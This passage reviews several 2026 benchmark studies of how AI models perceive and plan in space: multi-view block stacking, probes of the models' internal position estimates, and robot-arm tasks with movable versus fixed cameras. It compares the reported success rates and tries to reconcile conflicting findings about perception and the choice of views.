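*Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) separates the abilities further in a block-stacking test by using ordinary software for some of them. A model receives front and side photographs of two block arrangements, and the task is to find moves that turn one into the other. In the hardest set of small scenes, a single view can't show whether a blue block rests on the red block in front or on a purple one hidden behind it. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

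| What software takes over | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 73 |
| Planning | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Combining the views, and planning | 97 | 95 | 100 |

Relieving the models of the planning did not improve the results. When the models only had to list the stacks they saw in each view, and software resolved the contradictions, nearly every plan was correct. The models could read each view well enough but couldn't combine the views reliably.

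In scenes with 100 blocks, the two open models left out most of the blocks, so they solved nothing even with the software's help, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84%. The software has an advantage because it assumes that the blocks form straight vertical stacks, but giving the open models rules like this in the prompt raised their success to 3% at most. The test doesn't measure control, because no part has to move past an obstacle.

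*SpatialProbe* trained simple programs to read an object's position or direction from the numbers that 18 open models compute internally. These programs were often much more accurate than the models' own answers, so the models computed some of this information but didn't use it. When a prompt described an object being turned, the internal numbers reflected that something had happened to it, but not its new direction. The models tended to treat any turn as a half turn. All 18 models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may work differently.

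GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 54% of attempts on 48 of *SpatialProbe*'s robot-arm tasks, even though software planned the arm's path for it, compared with 84% in SpaceAct. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one possible reason for the lower score is that the camera in *SpatialProbe* can't move.

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a movable camera can matter. Its agents control a simulated robot arm in millimetres and choose their own views. The three best models, Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each solved 51% to 54% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. In a separate comparison, replacing the movable camera with five fixed views at every step lowered these models' success rates by 22 to 30 percentage points. Qwen put a cube in a bowl in 85% of attempts with the movable camera and 5% with the fixed views.

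Human reviewers judged that all three models found the right object every time, but even the best model at judging the relation between gripper and object, Qwen, was right in only 79% of attempts. Identifying the object to pick up is evidently much easier for the models than seeing how far the gripper is from it. In a few selected examples from *SpatialHarness* (2026), robot agents avoided collisions once they had extra views and measurements, but these examples don't show how often this works.

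*ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 on questions that an agent can't answer from its starting point, such as how many objects there are when some are out of sight. The models largely succeeded when given the pictures from a correct route, so Hong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from choosing the wrong actions, not from weak perception. Some kinds of question stayed hard even with the right pictures.

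The two findings are easier to reconcile if we treat choosing a view and reading it as separate skills. In SpaceAct, an agent given exact positions needs neither skill, so the gain could come from removing the need for either one. Giving agents the most useful pictures but no coordinates would show how much each skill contributes. Many ESI-Bench questions also need no precise measurement, whereas an agent moving a shape through a gap in a wall can misjudge the gap even with the best possible view.
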